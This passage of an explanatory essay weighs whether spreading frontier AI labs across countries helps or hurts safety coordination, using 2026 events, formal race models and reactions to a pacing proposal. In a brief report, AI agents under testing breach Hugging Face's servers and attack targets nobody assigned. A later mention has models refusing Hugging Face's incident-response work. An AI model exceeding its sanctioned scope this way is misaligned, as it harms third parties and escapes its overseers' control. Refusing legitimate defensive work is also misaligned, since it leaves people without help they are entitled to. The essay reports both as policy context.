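# Does spreading frontier AI labs across more countries help or hurt safety coordination?

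## What it means to spread frontier labs, and what coordination requires

A frontier lab is an organisation that trains AI models at or very near the highest capability yet reached. Only a handful exist. The leaders are American, their closest challengers are Chinese, and governments in Europe, the Gulf and Asia are paying for labs of their own. It isn't obvious whether this will make AI development easier or harder to keep safe. A new lab in another country adds a competitor with a reason to hurry, but it also adds a government that could inspect a lab or slow it down.

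Events in June 2026 made the question pressing. Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, had just extended access to Mythos, its most advanced model, to governments and institutions in fifteen partner countries. Less than two weeks later, the US government directed the company to cut off all foreign access to Mythos and to Fable, a more limited public version (Winter-Levy, *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race*, 2026). Anthropic could not verify users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone (Brookings, *Middle power AI agency*, 2026). The interruption lasted nearly three weeks, according to Nolan (*Mistral says its new model, Large 4, is the best open model*, 2026). The US government also temporarily kept OpenAI from releasing GPT-5.6 to the public.

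These facts support two opposite conclusions. For a ministry in Paris or Seoul, the cut-off was a reason to want sovereign AI, meaning AI capability that a state controls or can rely on without another government's permission. For someone worried about dangerous models, it showed that one government could stop two leading labs from serving or releasing their best work, because both labs answer to that government. With more frontier labs in more countries, states would depend less on a foreign government for access to AI, but any one government would also have less power to restrain the leading labs.

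### Four things that can spread

A jurisdiction is a territory whose government can make and enforce law over a lab, its staff or its machines. A lab, its staff and its machines can be in different jurisdictions, so "spreading labs across countries" can mean changing where the owner is based, where the researchers work, where the compute is located (the chips, data centres and electricity used to train and run the models), or where the funding comes from.

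A frontier lab can be based in one country and owned in another. Google DeepMind has its headquarters and many of its researchers in London, but its owner is Alphabet, Google's American parent. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI models, lists the lab under both the United States and the United Kingdom in its table comparing American and Chinese models, but under the United States alone in its table comparing open and closed models. Britain already has a frontier lab if labs are counted by where their staff work, but none if they are counted by ownership. The difference matters most when the two governments disagree. The British government can regulate what the lab does in London, but Alphabet decides what the lab builds and can move the work elsewhere.

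Data centres in the Gulf put compute in a different country from the rest of a frontier lab. Amazon and Microsoft own data centres in the region. In 2025 the Emirati company G42 committed to build a site in Abu Dhabi, called Stargate, that OpenAI and Oracle would operate. The machines are subject to Emirati law and the operators to American law. Hosting these data centres doesn't give the Emirates a frontier lab, but it may let the Emirati government shut the machines off.

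Statistics on compute can mislead for the same reason. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that 72% of AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China. It also estimates that five American companies owned 71% of the world's total at the end of 2025. The first estimate is based on where chips are located and the second on who owns them, so a chip in an Amazon data center in Bahrain would add only to the American share in the second.

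Financial dependence is easier to overlook. Mistral, the French company that is Europe's best-known model developer, relies increasingly on Microsoft for financing and customers, according to Brookings. Noetra, a Japanese venture building models for robots and factories, has 44 investors and the backing of a state agency, but its planned cluster of about 27,500 Nvidia chips exposes it to American export law. Mistral also uses Nvidia chips, although it trained its latest model in its own European data centres and offers a version that it operates under European law.

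Each kind of spread gives a government a different power over a lab. The owner's government can forbid a release. The government where the researchers work can apply its labour and safety law to them. A government that hosts the compute can inspect the machines or cut them off, and one that funds the lab can attach conditions to the next payment. Anyone who argues that more countries means more oversight has to specify which of these powers they mean.

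### New rivals, relocated labs and followers

A country can gain a frontier lab by buying an existing one or by building a new one. If Britain bought DeepMind from Alphabet, one more government would have full authority over a frontier lab, but the number of labs would stay the same. If Britain instead funded a new lab that succeeded, there would also be one more competitor. Claims about legal reach apply to both cases, but warnings about racing (developing as fast as possible for fear that a rival will get ahead) apply mainly to the second.

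In practice, a new rival can also be a relocation of existing talent. Arthur Mensch, from Google DeepMind, founded Mistral in Paris in 2023 with Guillaume Lample and Timothée Lacroix, both from Meta, so the new company also moved a small amount of talent out of American-owned labs.

The other distinction is between joining the frontier and following it. A fast follower is a developer that stays some months behind the frontier and does not try to lead it. South Korea is trying both at once. Its government has run a contest to build a national model, which it narrowed in August to teams led by LG AI Research, SK Telecom and Upstage (Lee, 2026, *LG AI Research, SK Telecom, Upstage survive next cut*). The government also plans a separate frontier programme, due to begin in March 2027. Lee (2026), in *Korea's 2-track AI strategy casts uncertainty over sovereign model project*, found it unclear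 how the two efforts would divide the work. The difference matters for safety because a Korean lab level with OpenAI would put much more pressure on the leading labs than a useful Korean model a year behind them.

Most advice to middle powers, meaning countries other than the United States and China with significant economic or technical strength, favours following or specialising. Chatham House's *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026) lists four routes to sovereign AI: specialise in one part of the supply chain, align with one of the two superpowers, share sovereignty with other countries, or hedge by using AI from several places. Of these, only sharing sovereignty leads naturally to another frontier lab. Brookings holds that no middle power can match the United States or China in everything from chips to applications, and recommends concentrating on industrial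 AI.

How long governments will accept that advice depends on what Winter-Levy calls the frontier premium, the gap in usefulness between the best models and cheap or open alternatives. If the premium is small, a follower gets most of the benefit anyway and has little reason to join the race. If it is large and progress is fast, Washington has the means and the incentive to restrict its best systems, and exclusion does more harm to the countries shut out. Governments would then be most tempted to build a rival when the race was already most intense.

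### Who is at the frontier in late 2026

Since 2023 every model at the frontier of Epoch AI's capability index has come from the United States, with Chinese models an average of seven months behind. That comparison runs to the end of 2025, but American companies still lead newer rankings. On 27 October 2026 the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis (2026) published a new version of its index, which combines nine tests of coding, science, office work and general knowledge. Models from Anthropic and OpenAI held the top five places. Twelve days later a new Google model led, according to *Google prend la tête, un seul classement ne suffit plus* (Souissi, 2026).

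Mistral Large 4, whose weights the company published on 29 October, scores well below them. *Le Chonk on the Scales* (Maier, 2026) puts its score on the current index at 26.

| Model | Developer | Country of ownership | Index score | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | Google | United States | 60 | Souissi |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | United States | 59 | Souissi |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | United States | 57 (27 October) | Artificial Analysis |
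| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot AI | China | 46 | Souissi |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | DeepSeek | China | 33 | Souissi |
| GLM-5.3 | Z.ai | China | 32 | Souissi |
| Mistral Large 4 | Mistral | France | 26 | Maier |

The four models in the lower half are open-weight, meaning their developers have published the trained parameters, so anyone with the hardware can run or alter the models.

A single index can hide the fact that a lab is near the frontier in one skill and far behind in another. Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 67% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding agents, beating every American model that Artificial Analysis measured. But it scored 34% on a test of scientific research tasks, compared with 63% for GPT-6 Astra. Mistral reports 41% for Large 4 on the coding test.

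Which country ranks third, behind the United States and China, is also uncertain. Downing (2026), in *Mistral’s new Large 4 trails some Chinese open models in independent tests*, reported that Artificial Analysis scored the preview of Large 4 at 38 on the index then in use, which made it the best model from outside those two countries. But in August a model from the South Korean start-up Motif Technologies had scored 47 on an earlier version of that index, according to 서 (2026), in *독파모 글로벌 AI 벤치마크 평가 '이변'...후발 주자 모티프 선두(종합)*. Artificial Analysis changes the tests between versions, so the two scores don't establish which model is better. In June, officials privately told Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) that Chinese and Japanese models had closed in faster than intelligence agencies expected. But no Japanese model appeared among the leaders that Artificial Analysis named in October.

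CEPA, a think tank on transatlantic policy, concluded before Large 4 was released that no European model was near the top, and that remains true after the release. On present evidence, no frontier lab is yet owned outside the United States and China. Developers elsewhere are behind the frontier, some of them far behind.

### A ladder of coordination

Safety coordination means developers or governments acting together to lower AI risk by sharing information, testing models, setting common standards or limiting the speed of development. Some of these are much harder than others because they require participants to give up more.

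Sharing incident reports requires less of labs than other forms of coordination. In July 2026, during testing, OpenAI models breached the servers of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts open models. Any lab that runs similar tests would want to know how it happened. Telling them might embarrass OpenAI and reveal a few details of its methods, but it would not delay its next model. Having more labs should help here, since each sees failures that the others have not, and one lab's report is still useful if another lab doesn't share its own. The main risk is that a government treats the failures of its national lab as a state secret.

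Joint testing requires a lab to give outsiders access to a model, often before release. Safety institutes, government bodies that test advanced models and study their risks, would do much of this work. Before Mistral published the weights of Large 4, it said it was giving security firms, vetted partners and state authorities a version with reduced moderation to test. A domestic lab can provide its country's institute with models to test and people who understand them. But a ministry that has funded a national champion may be reluctant to let foreign testers examine the lab's models.

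When coordination involves common standards, one participant's conduct can undo another's. One cybersecurity test asks a model to reproduce a real flaw in open-source software and then patch it. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra score near zero because they refuse the task. Mistral's Large 4 scores 82%, and the company advertises the result, arguing that defenders must often prove a flaw is real before they can fix it. The July breach gives that argument some support. When Hugging Face's own team tried to respond, Anthropic's models refused much of the work, and the team switched to an open model from Z.ai in China. But the switch also shows that a restriction in one country can send users to a lab in another. Maier adds that once weights are public, anyone can train the refusals away. A standard that binds only the developer then does little to limit how the model is used.

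The hardest step is a verified limit on how fast labs develop new capabilities. This is the strongest form of pacing, which means slowing capability development so that safety research and institutions can keep up. Each lab would give up a possible lead and have to prove to its rivals that it was complying, most plausibly by opening its compute to inspection. A single capable lab outside the agreement could take the lead instead, and fear of that could be enough to keep the others from signing.

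The labs' capability matters as much as their number. Mistral says it trained Large 4 on a 10-megawatt cluster, a fraction of what its competitors use. A lab of that size could stay outside a speed limit without undermining it, as long as small clusters can't reach the frontier. A new lab might therefore improve incident reporting without affecting a speed limit, then become an obstacle to the limit a few years later if it catches up.

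### The channels through which spread acts

Spreading frontier labs affects safety coordination most directly through the number of rivals. A new frontier lab adds a rival, relocating a lab doesn't change the number, and merging national projects would reduce it.

The effect of spreading labs also depends on how hostile the rivals are to each other. Formal models of AI races include this as "enmity", which is how much worse a team thinks it is for a rival to win than to win itself. Two labs in friendly countries may mind each other's success less than an American and a Chinese lab do, but an alliance doesn't guarantee this. Brookings describes a draft State Department letter to countries that had signed an American statement on AI. The draft said that membership of Pax Silica, a US-led supply-chain pact, was incompatible with "duplicative initiatives whose expectations conflict with our own".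 The immediate target was a Chinese-led organisation, but Brookings reads the wording as broad enough to cover projects among America's allies.

The size of the leader's margin also matters, because a lab that is a year ahead can spend a month on safety checks and still be first. Google and Anthropic were one index point apart in November, which leaves neither much room for delay. A lab in Paris or Seoul that trails them hardly changes this, but a new lab level with them would leave even less room.

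Visibility of progress has a less predictable effect, because labs that can see how close their rivals are may be more or less careful than labs that have to guess. Publishing weights makes progress easier to see, while a secret state programme hides it. Even published models are hard to compare with their rivals. When Artificial Analysis revised its index in October, the measured gap between the best closed and best open-weight models went from 3 points to 12.

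The last question is who can impose a common rule, meaning a limit that binds every lab at once. Because the leading labs are all American, Washington could bind all of them by itself, and an agreement with Beijing would also cover their nearest challengers. If a frontier lab were owned in France or Japan, a common rule would need that country's consent too. How far that country could hold out would depend on where the lab gets its chips. As long as they come from Nvidia, Washington would keep some influence over the lab, whoever owns it.

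## How extra rivals change the choice between speed and safety

A lab that spends time on safety gives up some speed, and that loss matters more when a rival is close behind. Several research groups have built formal models of this choice. They can add a rival to a model and recalculate the risk, which nobody can do with real labs. But the result depends on what they assume about the prize for winning, the danger, and how much each lab knows about the others.

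### The leader's margin

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), the starting point for much of this work, models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team's capability is a random number between 0 and some maximum μ, with every value equally likely. Each team then chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s, where s is the winner's own safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster.

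A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. A team doesn't care who wins if e = 0, and thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster if e = 1.

Suppose everyone's capability is public, and the leader is ahead of the second team by Δ. If the leader's safety is s, the second team can overtake only by setting its own safety below s − Δ, which gives it a chance of success just under s − Δ. If it lets the leader win, it gets (1 − e)s, where e is enmity. Overtaking is better for the second team only when s − Δ is greater than (1 − e)s, which simplifies to s greater than Δ/e. So the leader can raise its safety to Δ/e without giving the second team a reason to overtake. If the lead is at least as large as the enmity, the leader can take full precautions.

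When capability ranges from 0 to 1 and enmity is 1, the leader's safety equals its lead. The random capabilities of n teams divide that range into n + 1 gaps of equal average size, so the expected lead is 1/(n + 1). Expected safety is therefore 1/3 with two teams and 1/6 with five, so the risk of disaster rises from 67% to 83%. The paper's general formula for disaster risk in this range, 1 − μ/(e(n + 1)), gives the same figures.

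Extra teams do harm here only by shrinking the leader's margin over the second-place team. A new team that comes third or lower doesn't change that margin, so the leader's level of safety stays the same. Risk rises on average because each new team makes it more likely that some team will be close behind the leader.

Armstrong and colleagues also solve the race for teams that know only their own capability and for teams that know nobody's, including their own. With capability between 0 and 1, their formulas give these risks of disaster:

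| Whose capability teams know | Enmity | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone's | 1 | 67% | 83% |
| Everyone's | 0.5 | 42% | 67% |
| Only their own | 1 | 67% | 83% |
| Only their own | 0.5 | 56% | 72% |
| Nobody's | 1 | 50% | 80% |
| Nobody's | 0.5 | 0% | 60% |

When capabilities are public, five teams with half the enmity are about as dangerous as two teams with full enmity. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) adds a pledge by the winner to donate part of its profits, which can lower effective enmity without making the teams friendlier. If the winner gives away half its profits, and every team values the donations as highly as its own profits, effective enmity halves, which would roughly cancel the effect of the three extra teams in this example.

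When teams don't know anyone's capability, including their own, they all choose the same safety level, and the race can stay safe up to a certain number of teams. If μ is 3 and enmity is 1, three teams take no risk, but adding a fourth raises the risk of disaster to 25%.

Extra teams can make a race safer rather than more dangerous when each team knows only its own capability. Only weak teams then take large risks, and a crowded race is less likely to have a weak winner. This outweighs the extra competition only when capability counts for much more than risk-taking, and such races are already fairly safe. At enmity 0.5, for example, a five-team race becomes safer than a two-team race once μ passes about 3.8, where the risk is already down to about 5%.

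In 2013 Armstrong and colleagues thought AI developers effectively did not know their own capability, because nobody knew how hard AI would be to build. Labs can now follow one another on public rankings, which is closer to the case where capabilities are public and extra teams always add risk. A secret state programme would hide some of this information again, with an uncertain effect on risk. In *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) modelled states competing over a dangerous military technology and found that revealing rivals' capabilities has two opposing effects on risk. They also found that a race is usually more dangerous when small performance leads strongly affect who wins.

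### Splitting a fixed pool of resources

In Armstrong's race, chance decides how capable each team is. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) instead models firms that choose how to use scarce resources as they race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems that match or exceed people across a wide range of mental work. Each firm divides its resources between speed, which improves its chance of being first, and safety, which makes catastrophe less likely but delays AGI.

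If the industry splits a fixed pool of resources among more firms, each firm devotes a larger share to speed, so more of the total goes to speed and less to safety. AGI then arrives sooner and is more likely to cause a catastrophe.

A firm expects to gain from achieving AGI only if the market is below a critical size. Above that size, the danger is so great that achieving AGI has negative expected value, yet the firms keep racing. UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where two of the authors work, reports Dziuda's explanation that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it had taken part in the race, so it may as well try to win.

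Suppose, for illustration, that AGI is worth 1 to the winner if there is no catastrophe, that every firm loses 10 if there is one, and that the chance of catastrophe is 20%. Even a firm certain of winning would expect to lose 1.2. A firm that drops out while the others continue at the same risk expects to lose 2, but if it races with an even chance of winning, it expects to lose only 1.6. Every firm would be better off if nobody built AGI, but no firm can bring that about by dropping out alone. The example assumes that one firm's exit doesn't make the race any safer, which is less plausible when there are only two firms.

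*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches a similar result using a different kind of model, in which firms choose when to invest and deploy. Competitive pressure can push firms to move as fast as possible despite expected losses, even when the shared catastrophe would be existential. The paper proposes well-designed private liability as a deterrent, but this would be hard to apply to a lab whose own government would have to enforce it.

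In the model of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, giving each firm more resources always brings AGI closer. It also lowers the risk of catastrophe when the number of competitors is below the critical market size, because firms can afford more safety work as well as more speed, but raises the risk when the number is above it. Dziuda therefore favours both limiting the number of competitors and supporting those that remain.

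According to UChicago Harris, a new public project that puts safety ahead of speed could nevertheless provide a safer route to AGI and encourage private competitors to be more cautious. More generally, when one firm in the model can convincingly commit to moving slowly, its rivals slow down too, because they have less to fear from being careful. The benefit of a public project appears only under some conditions, and it depends on how the lab behaves, since a government lab with orders to catch up with OpenAI would be one more competitor.

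### Eighteen months or sixty-nine

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) tries to separate the reasons labs race and to estimate how long the "takeoff period" lasts as a result. This period starts when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab divides its compute among customers, capability research and safety research. Safety research always gets 5%, so labs choose only how to split the rest between customers and capability research. A catastrophe at any lab destroys what all of them stand to gain.

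Slower research gives safety knowledge more time to build up before models become more powerful, but it also exposes the world to each generation of risky models for longer. In Gan's main scenario, the added safety knowledge outweighs the longer exposure, so delay reduces the danger.

| Situation | Compute spent on capability research | Takeoff period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two labs racing | 11% | 27.7 months | 53% |
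| Three labs racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Four or five labs racing | 95% | 14.6 months | 81% |
| Three labs, no prize for speed | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Common rule, at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |

These numbers describe a scenario and are not forecasts. The 18 months and the 75% come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan then set the reward for arriving early so that three labs would choose to spend half their compute on capability research. The length of the race is therefore an input, from which the model calculates the 69 months under a common rule.

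Racing labs accept less delay than they would under a common rule, for two reasons. First, arriving earlier improves a lab's chance of commercial leadership, although the industry as a whole gains nothing from who wins. Second, each of three labs counts only a third of the danger its own speed adds. Gan calculates how much an extra month of delay must reduce the cumulative hazard before a lab will accept it. Under a common rule, a reduction of 0.25 percentage points is enough. One of three racing labs requires 8.3 points, of which 7.5 come from the competition for leadership.

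The contest's share of the difference in catastrophe risk between racing and a common rule depends on whether Gan removes the contest or the shared hazard first. Removing the contest first eliminates 91% of the difference, but if the shared hazard is removed first, the contest accounts for only 39%. The order matters because the two causes multiply each other. A lab that counts a third of the danger gives three times as much weight to every private gain from speed. Averaged over both orders, the contest explains 65% of the difference when the starting risk is 75%, and 44% when it is 25%.

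In Gan's main scenario, adding labs makes the race faster. This result depends on the assumption that the total hazard at a given speed stays the same as labs join, so each lab's share shrinks. Gan also tries the alternative, in which every lab adds its own fixed hazard. Labs may then slow down a little as their number grows beyond three, but total risk still rises in every case Gan calculates, up to five labs.

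One lab's restraint reduces risk much less than a rule that binds every lab. If one of the three adopts the common-rule pace alone, the others cut their research share from 50% to 35%, and the risk falls from 75% to 57%, about a quarter of the reduction if all three adopted it. Gan is also less sure than Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues that rivals will follow. When one lab slows down slightly, its rivals do the same only if the prize, relative to what each lab would keep without winning, is larger than N(N − 2), where N is the number of labs. That threshold rises from 3 for three labs to 8 for four, so restraint is less likely to spread with each extra lab.

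Requiring more safety work without limiting speed has a similar weakness. If every lab spends 25% of its compute on safety, racing labs respond by raising capability research to 75%, and the risk is still 54%, compared with 4% for the same safety spending under a common rule. Gan makes this objection to the White House Accord of September 2026, a voluntary agreement that covers safety audits but not speed.

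Fully open research would remove both causes. If every lab published its capability findings immediately, no lab could get ahead, so there would be no contest to win. Each lab's research would also advance every other lab's models, so the lab would have to take into account all the danger its research added. In the model, labs then slow to the same pace as under a common rule. Real open releases fall well short of this, because a developer that publishes a model's weights after training has already had a head start and may keep its methods private. Gan also leaves out foreign rivals, which could use the published findings. With frontier labs in several countries, the result would hold only if all of them published.

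The model can't be fitted under some plausible assumptions. If the takeoff period is shorter than about 13 months, no reward for speed makes labs settle at 50%. The same is true if the chance of catastrophe at full speed is below about 12%, because labs would then go past 50% even without a contest. Gan notes that surveys of AI researchers give medians of 5% to 10%, but those figures don't assume a full-speed takeoff, which Gan expects to be riskier.

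### When competition makes labs wait

Two rivals may both delay release if each wants the other to discover the danger. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) models two firms that can release an AI system now, or test it privately and release it later. The tests may miss a fault, but release reveals for certain whether a system is safe. A firm can withdraw an unsafe system, but only after the system has done harm. If both systems prove safe, a firm that released early keeps more than half the market.

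Under their rules, a race can start even if waiting is more profitable for both firms. Suppose each system has an independent 20% chance of being unsafe and private tests are perfect. A firm with the whole market earns 1 from a safe system, and harm costs it 5. A firm that releases alone therefore expects to lose 0.2 in the first period. If early release secures 90% of the later market instead of half, the firm gains 0.4 whenever both systems are safe, which happens 64% of the time. This expected gain of 0.256 exceeds the loss, so both firms release untested systems.

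If early release secures only 75% of the market, the gain is 0.16, which is too small for a firm to release first. But if its rival releases early, the two split the market and the liability, so each loses only 0.1 in the first period. The outcome is therefore stable whether both firms wait or both release early. Choi and colleagues call the early-release outcome a race driven by fear of missing out.

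The opposite happens when private tests are poor and the two systems are likely to share the same faults. Each firm can then learn a great deal by watching the other's release, so one or both may wait even when their joint profits would be highest if both entered. The paper's term for this, "insufficient entry", refers only to profit. When a catastrophe would greatly harm society, it is usually best for neither firm to release early.

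Similar technology also makes the harmful race more likely, because it raises the chance that both systems are safe, in which case the early mover has a rival to take market share from. So a new lab with different methods would add less pressure to race than one that copies the leaders. This argument covers only release, though, and a lab that delays releasing a model can still use it internally and train the next one.

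*Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn 2025), an earlier paper by a co-author of *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, reaches nearly the opposite conclusion about the number of rivals. In its model, each player decides how tightly to restrict its technology. Looser restrictions make the technology stronger, but the least restricted system anywhere determines the risk of catastrophe for everyone. A player that is more careful than the rest weakens its own position without reducing the risk, so in equilibrium all players choose the same level of restriction.

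A small loosening of safety is likely to change who wins when there are two players, but less so when there are more. The resulting gain in a player's chance of winning is proportional to (N − 1)/N², where N is the number of players. This falls from 0.25 with two players to 0.16 with five. Two players are therefore the worst case, provided that they would gain less from winning than they would lose in a catastrophe.

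Gan's labs also gain less from a small increase in speed once there are more than three of them. The models give different results because each of Gan's labs takes into account a smaller share of the danger as others join, while a player in Polborn's model who is about to become the most reckless faces the full increase in risk. Neither assumption is obviously right for AI. A leak or an accident at one lab adds to the danger from the others, which is closer to Gan's assumption, but Polborn's is better if one badly controlled model is enough to cause the catastrophe.

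Polborn's reassuring result is also fragile. The equilibrium depends entirely on the player that values winning most, so a third competitor more reckless than the first two could make things worse. An unrestricted race is also always an equilibrium, however many players there are, so the result holds only if the players settle on a more careful one.

### An experiment on falling behind

In the models, competitors calculate their best response. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) tested how people behave. It paired online participants as rival technology companies and analysed the choices of 338 of them. Each round, participants chose Safe or Unsafe development. Safe moved a company forward one step and Unsafe one and a half. Unsafe also earned 1.4 points more, whatever the other company did. The race lasted at least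 five rounds, after which each further round had a 20% chance of being the last. The company ahead at the end won 100 points.

The winner could still lose everything it had earned. The chance of this setback rose with the share of rounds in which it had chosen Unsafe, up to 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group. In the 60% group, a winner that had chosen Unsafe half the time faced a 30% chance of losing its payoff.

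The data supported neither preregistered hypothesis. People in the 90% group chose Unsafe about as often as people in the 60% group, and a separate test of risk appetite didn't predict their choices. The result in the title comes from a later, exploratory analysis of 2,888 decisions. The clearest pattern was imitation. When competitors were level, participants who had just chosen Safe had about 1.8 times the odds of switching to Unsafe if their opponent had just chosen Unsafe.

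The evidence on falling behind is weaker. When both players had just chosen Safe, each step a participant was ahead reduced their odds of choosing Unsafe by about a quarter. This estimate was barely statistically significant (p = 0.048), and it lost significance when the researchers left out each participant's first-round choice. Being ahead had no such effect on participants who had just chosen Unsafe against a Safe opponent.

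Every race had two competitors, so the experiment can't show whether a third would make people more reckless. An unsafe choice left the other company 0.4 points worse off that round and could make it lose the race, but a setback hurt only the company that had taken the risk, whereas in the models a catastrophe hurts everyone. The experiment supports the narrower claim that people copy a rival's risk-taking. A new lab that visibly cuts corners could therefore change how the others behave, even if its own AI models are never the most capable.

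### Countries instead of firms

In the models, national borders affect risk only by changing the number, strength or motives of the rivals. A British purchase of Google DeepMind would therefore change the risk only if the new owner cared more or less about winning than Alphabet does, or if the other labs came to see DeepMind as a different kind of rival.

The effect of a distant fast follower is harder to determine. In Armstrong's race with public capabilities, a lab in third place or below has no effect on the leader. Mistral, for instance, is too far behind to narrow Google's lead over Anthropic. In Gan's model, every competitor has some effect. If a fourth lab joined three equal leaders a year late, it would have about a 12% chance of winning the prize under the contest formula, compared with 25% if it were level with them. In both models, how close a national lab gets to the frontier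 matters more than its existence.

Public money complicates the models' assumption that labs care about profit. A government may keep funding a lab after private investors would have stopped, but it may also have less reason to want to be first. A government that wants sovereign AI mainly so that nobody can cut off its hospitals and ministries can settle for a reliable model that comes third, while one that wants a decisive military advantage has to win. In Gan's results, when the commercial prize makes up a quarter of what the labs stand to gain, three labs devote about 8% of their compute to capability research and the risk is 49%. When it makes up three quarters, they devote 95% and the risk is 81%. Those figures are for firms, but a state that sees AI as a contest for dominance would resemble the second case.

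Where a new rival's resources come from also matters. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues divide a fixed pool among more firms, whereas a national programme usually brings new money. Chips are closer to a fixed pool, at least while they are scarce, because a government's order may leave fewer for existing labs. A national programme could therefore add newly funded competition while also redistributing compute.

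National rivalry could also raise enmity. In Armstrong's example, going from two teams to three adds as much risk as raising enmity by a third. But Armstrong and colleagues' formula gives every pair of teams the same enmity, so it can't show what happens when a French lab would mind a Chinese victory more than an American one. Models with states as players don't settle this either. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) uses the United States and China as its two main actors, so it doesn't show what a third centre would do.

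*Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that one country's decision to race makes its opponents more likely to race too, so a government can't treat their behaviour as fixed. A government might instead assume that its rivals will race whatever it does. Racing would then be its best response, as in a prisoner's dilemma, where each side does better by defecting whatever the other chooses. The paper's argument applies to middle powers only if their labs are good enough to worry rival countries. A national programme far behind the frontier is unlikely to change American or Chinese plans.

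A government could also fund a strong lab and order it not to take the lead. In Armstrong's model, a second-placed team with no enmity never has a reason to overtake, so the leader can take full precautions however small its lead. A cautious national lab would then put no pressure on the leader to cut precautions, even when close to the frontier. But the leader has to know that the follower will hold back, and it has little reason to believe this if the government justifies its spending by promising to catch up with the Americans.

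## Why an agreement is harder or easier to keep with more parties

Labs choose how cautious to be with every new AI system, rather than just once as most race models assume, so a lab can promise to hold back for as long as its rivals do. Whether labs keep that promise depends partly on how many have to make it. In September 2026, the heads of several American labs backed a plan for mutual restraint, and the replies from Europe and China gave an early sign of who would join.

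### The call to pace the frontier

On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published the plan in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). He argued that companies must slow the rate at which they improve their models, because AI had begun to speed up its own development and the July attack on Hugging Face had shown how a group of AI agents could attack targets nobody had given them. He thought that even an extra year or two of safety research before models reached critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk.

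Under the plan, each frontier company would give outside evaluators access similar to an employee's to check its safety practices and report incidents. Companies in democratic countries would agree on common standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Democratic governments would also try to coordinate with authoritarian ones if they could verify compliance. Anthropic immediately committed to the outside evaluators, which it could do alone. Limits on speed require other companies to agree, and competitors who agree to slow down may break competition law. Amodei therefore asked the US government to mediate talks between companies or to permit them narrowly, according to Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic's Dario Amodei says the AI industry must slow down*.

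Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of SpaceXAI quickly endorsed the essay, and Altman promised to admit outside evaluators too (Berkowitz, 2026, *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development*). Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also expressed support. Many of their employees had already taken a public position in July, when 1,171 people at frontier companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), an open letter that had 1,386 signatures by mid-September. The letter asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for slowing automated AI development, but did not ask for an immediate slowdown.

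No lab owned outside the United States was among these early backers. *Europe's AI firms, playing catch-up, challenge US calls for slowdown* (Loeve, Howcroft and Ersen, 2026) reports that Mistral accused unnamed incumbents of using the moment to consolidate their position. The French finance minister, Roland Lescure, said he could see how the leaders would benefit from making everyone behind them slow down. Germany's digital ministry called a halt unrealistic because Europe needs digital sovereignty. At the end of September, Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, said the American debate had been a cover for some competitors' negligence. *'A cover for the negligence'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Mistral had no plans to slow down and that Mensch expected its next generation of models to close much of the gap with the American labs.

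Clément Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, wanted AI development to accelerate but supported the embedded evaluators. His position suggests that an agreement on inspection could attract companies that would reject a limit on the speed of development.

China objected to the terms. The same essay urged Washington to stop selling advanced chips and chip-making equipment to China. China's commerce ministry called it proof that the United States was seeking technological hegemony (Stan, 2026, *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*). Global Times' *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026) quoted Amodei as expecting the restrictions to widen America's lead "significantly over the next 3-5 years". Xiang Ligang, a Chinese technology commentator, saw a contradiction in asking for China's cooperation while trying to hold the country back.

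These critics are right that the plan favours the companies now in front, but that doesn't show that the danger is invented, since a leading company can both fear an accident and want to stay ahead. The objection matters more for enforcement, because a party that expects an agreement to keep it permanently behind has less to lose by breaking it.

Distrust also keeps individuals racing. Liu Shengyu, a researcher at the Chinese lab DeepSeek, wrote in September that if he slacked off, other companies' models would advance and end his career anyway. Zhang (2026), in *How Chinese AI Radicalizes*, quotes him as also saying he trusts neither Anthropic nor OpenAI to give everyone the best AI openly and cheaply.

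In November, Amodei (2026) went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposing American legislation that would include speed limits on AI systems building their own successors. He still wanted coordination with China alongside export controls. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) agreed that the United States has enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions. But he thought even Anthropic's standards were far too low, and that its attempt to lead on both capability and safety encourages others to race on both.

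### How repetition sustains restraint

Economists have studied a similar problem in cartels. Suppose N identical firms agree to keep their price high and split a total profit of 1 each period. A firm that undercuts the others takes the whole profit for one period. The others then start a price war, and no firm makes a profit again.

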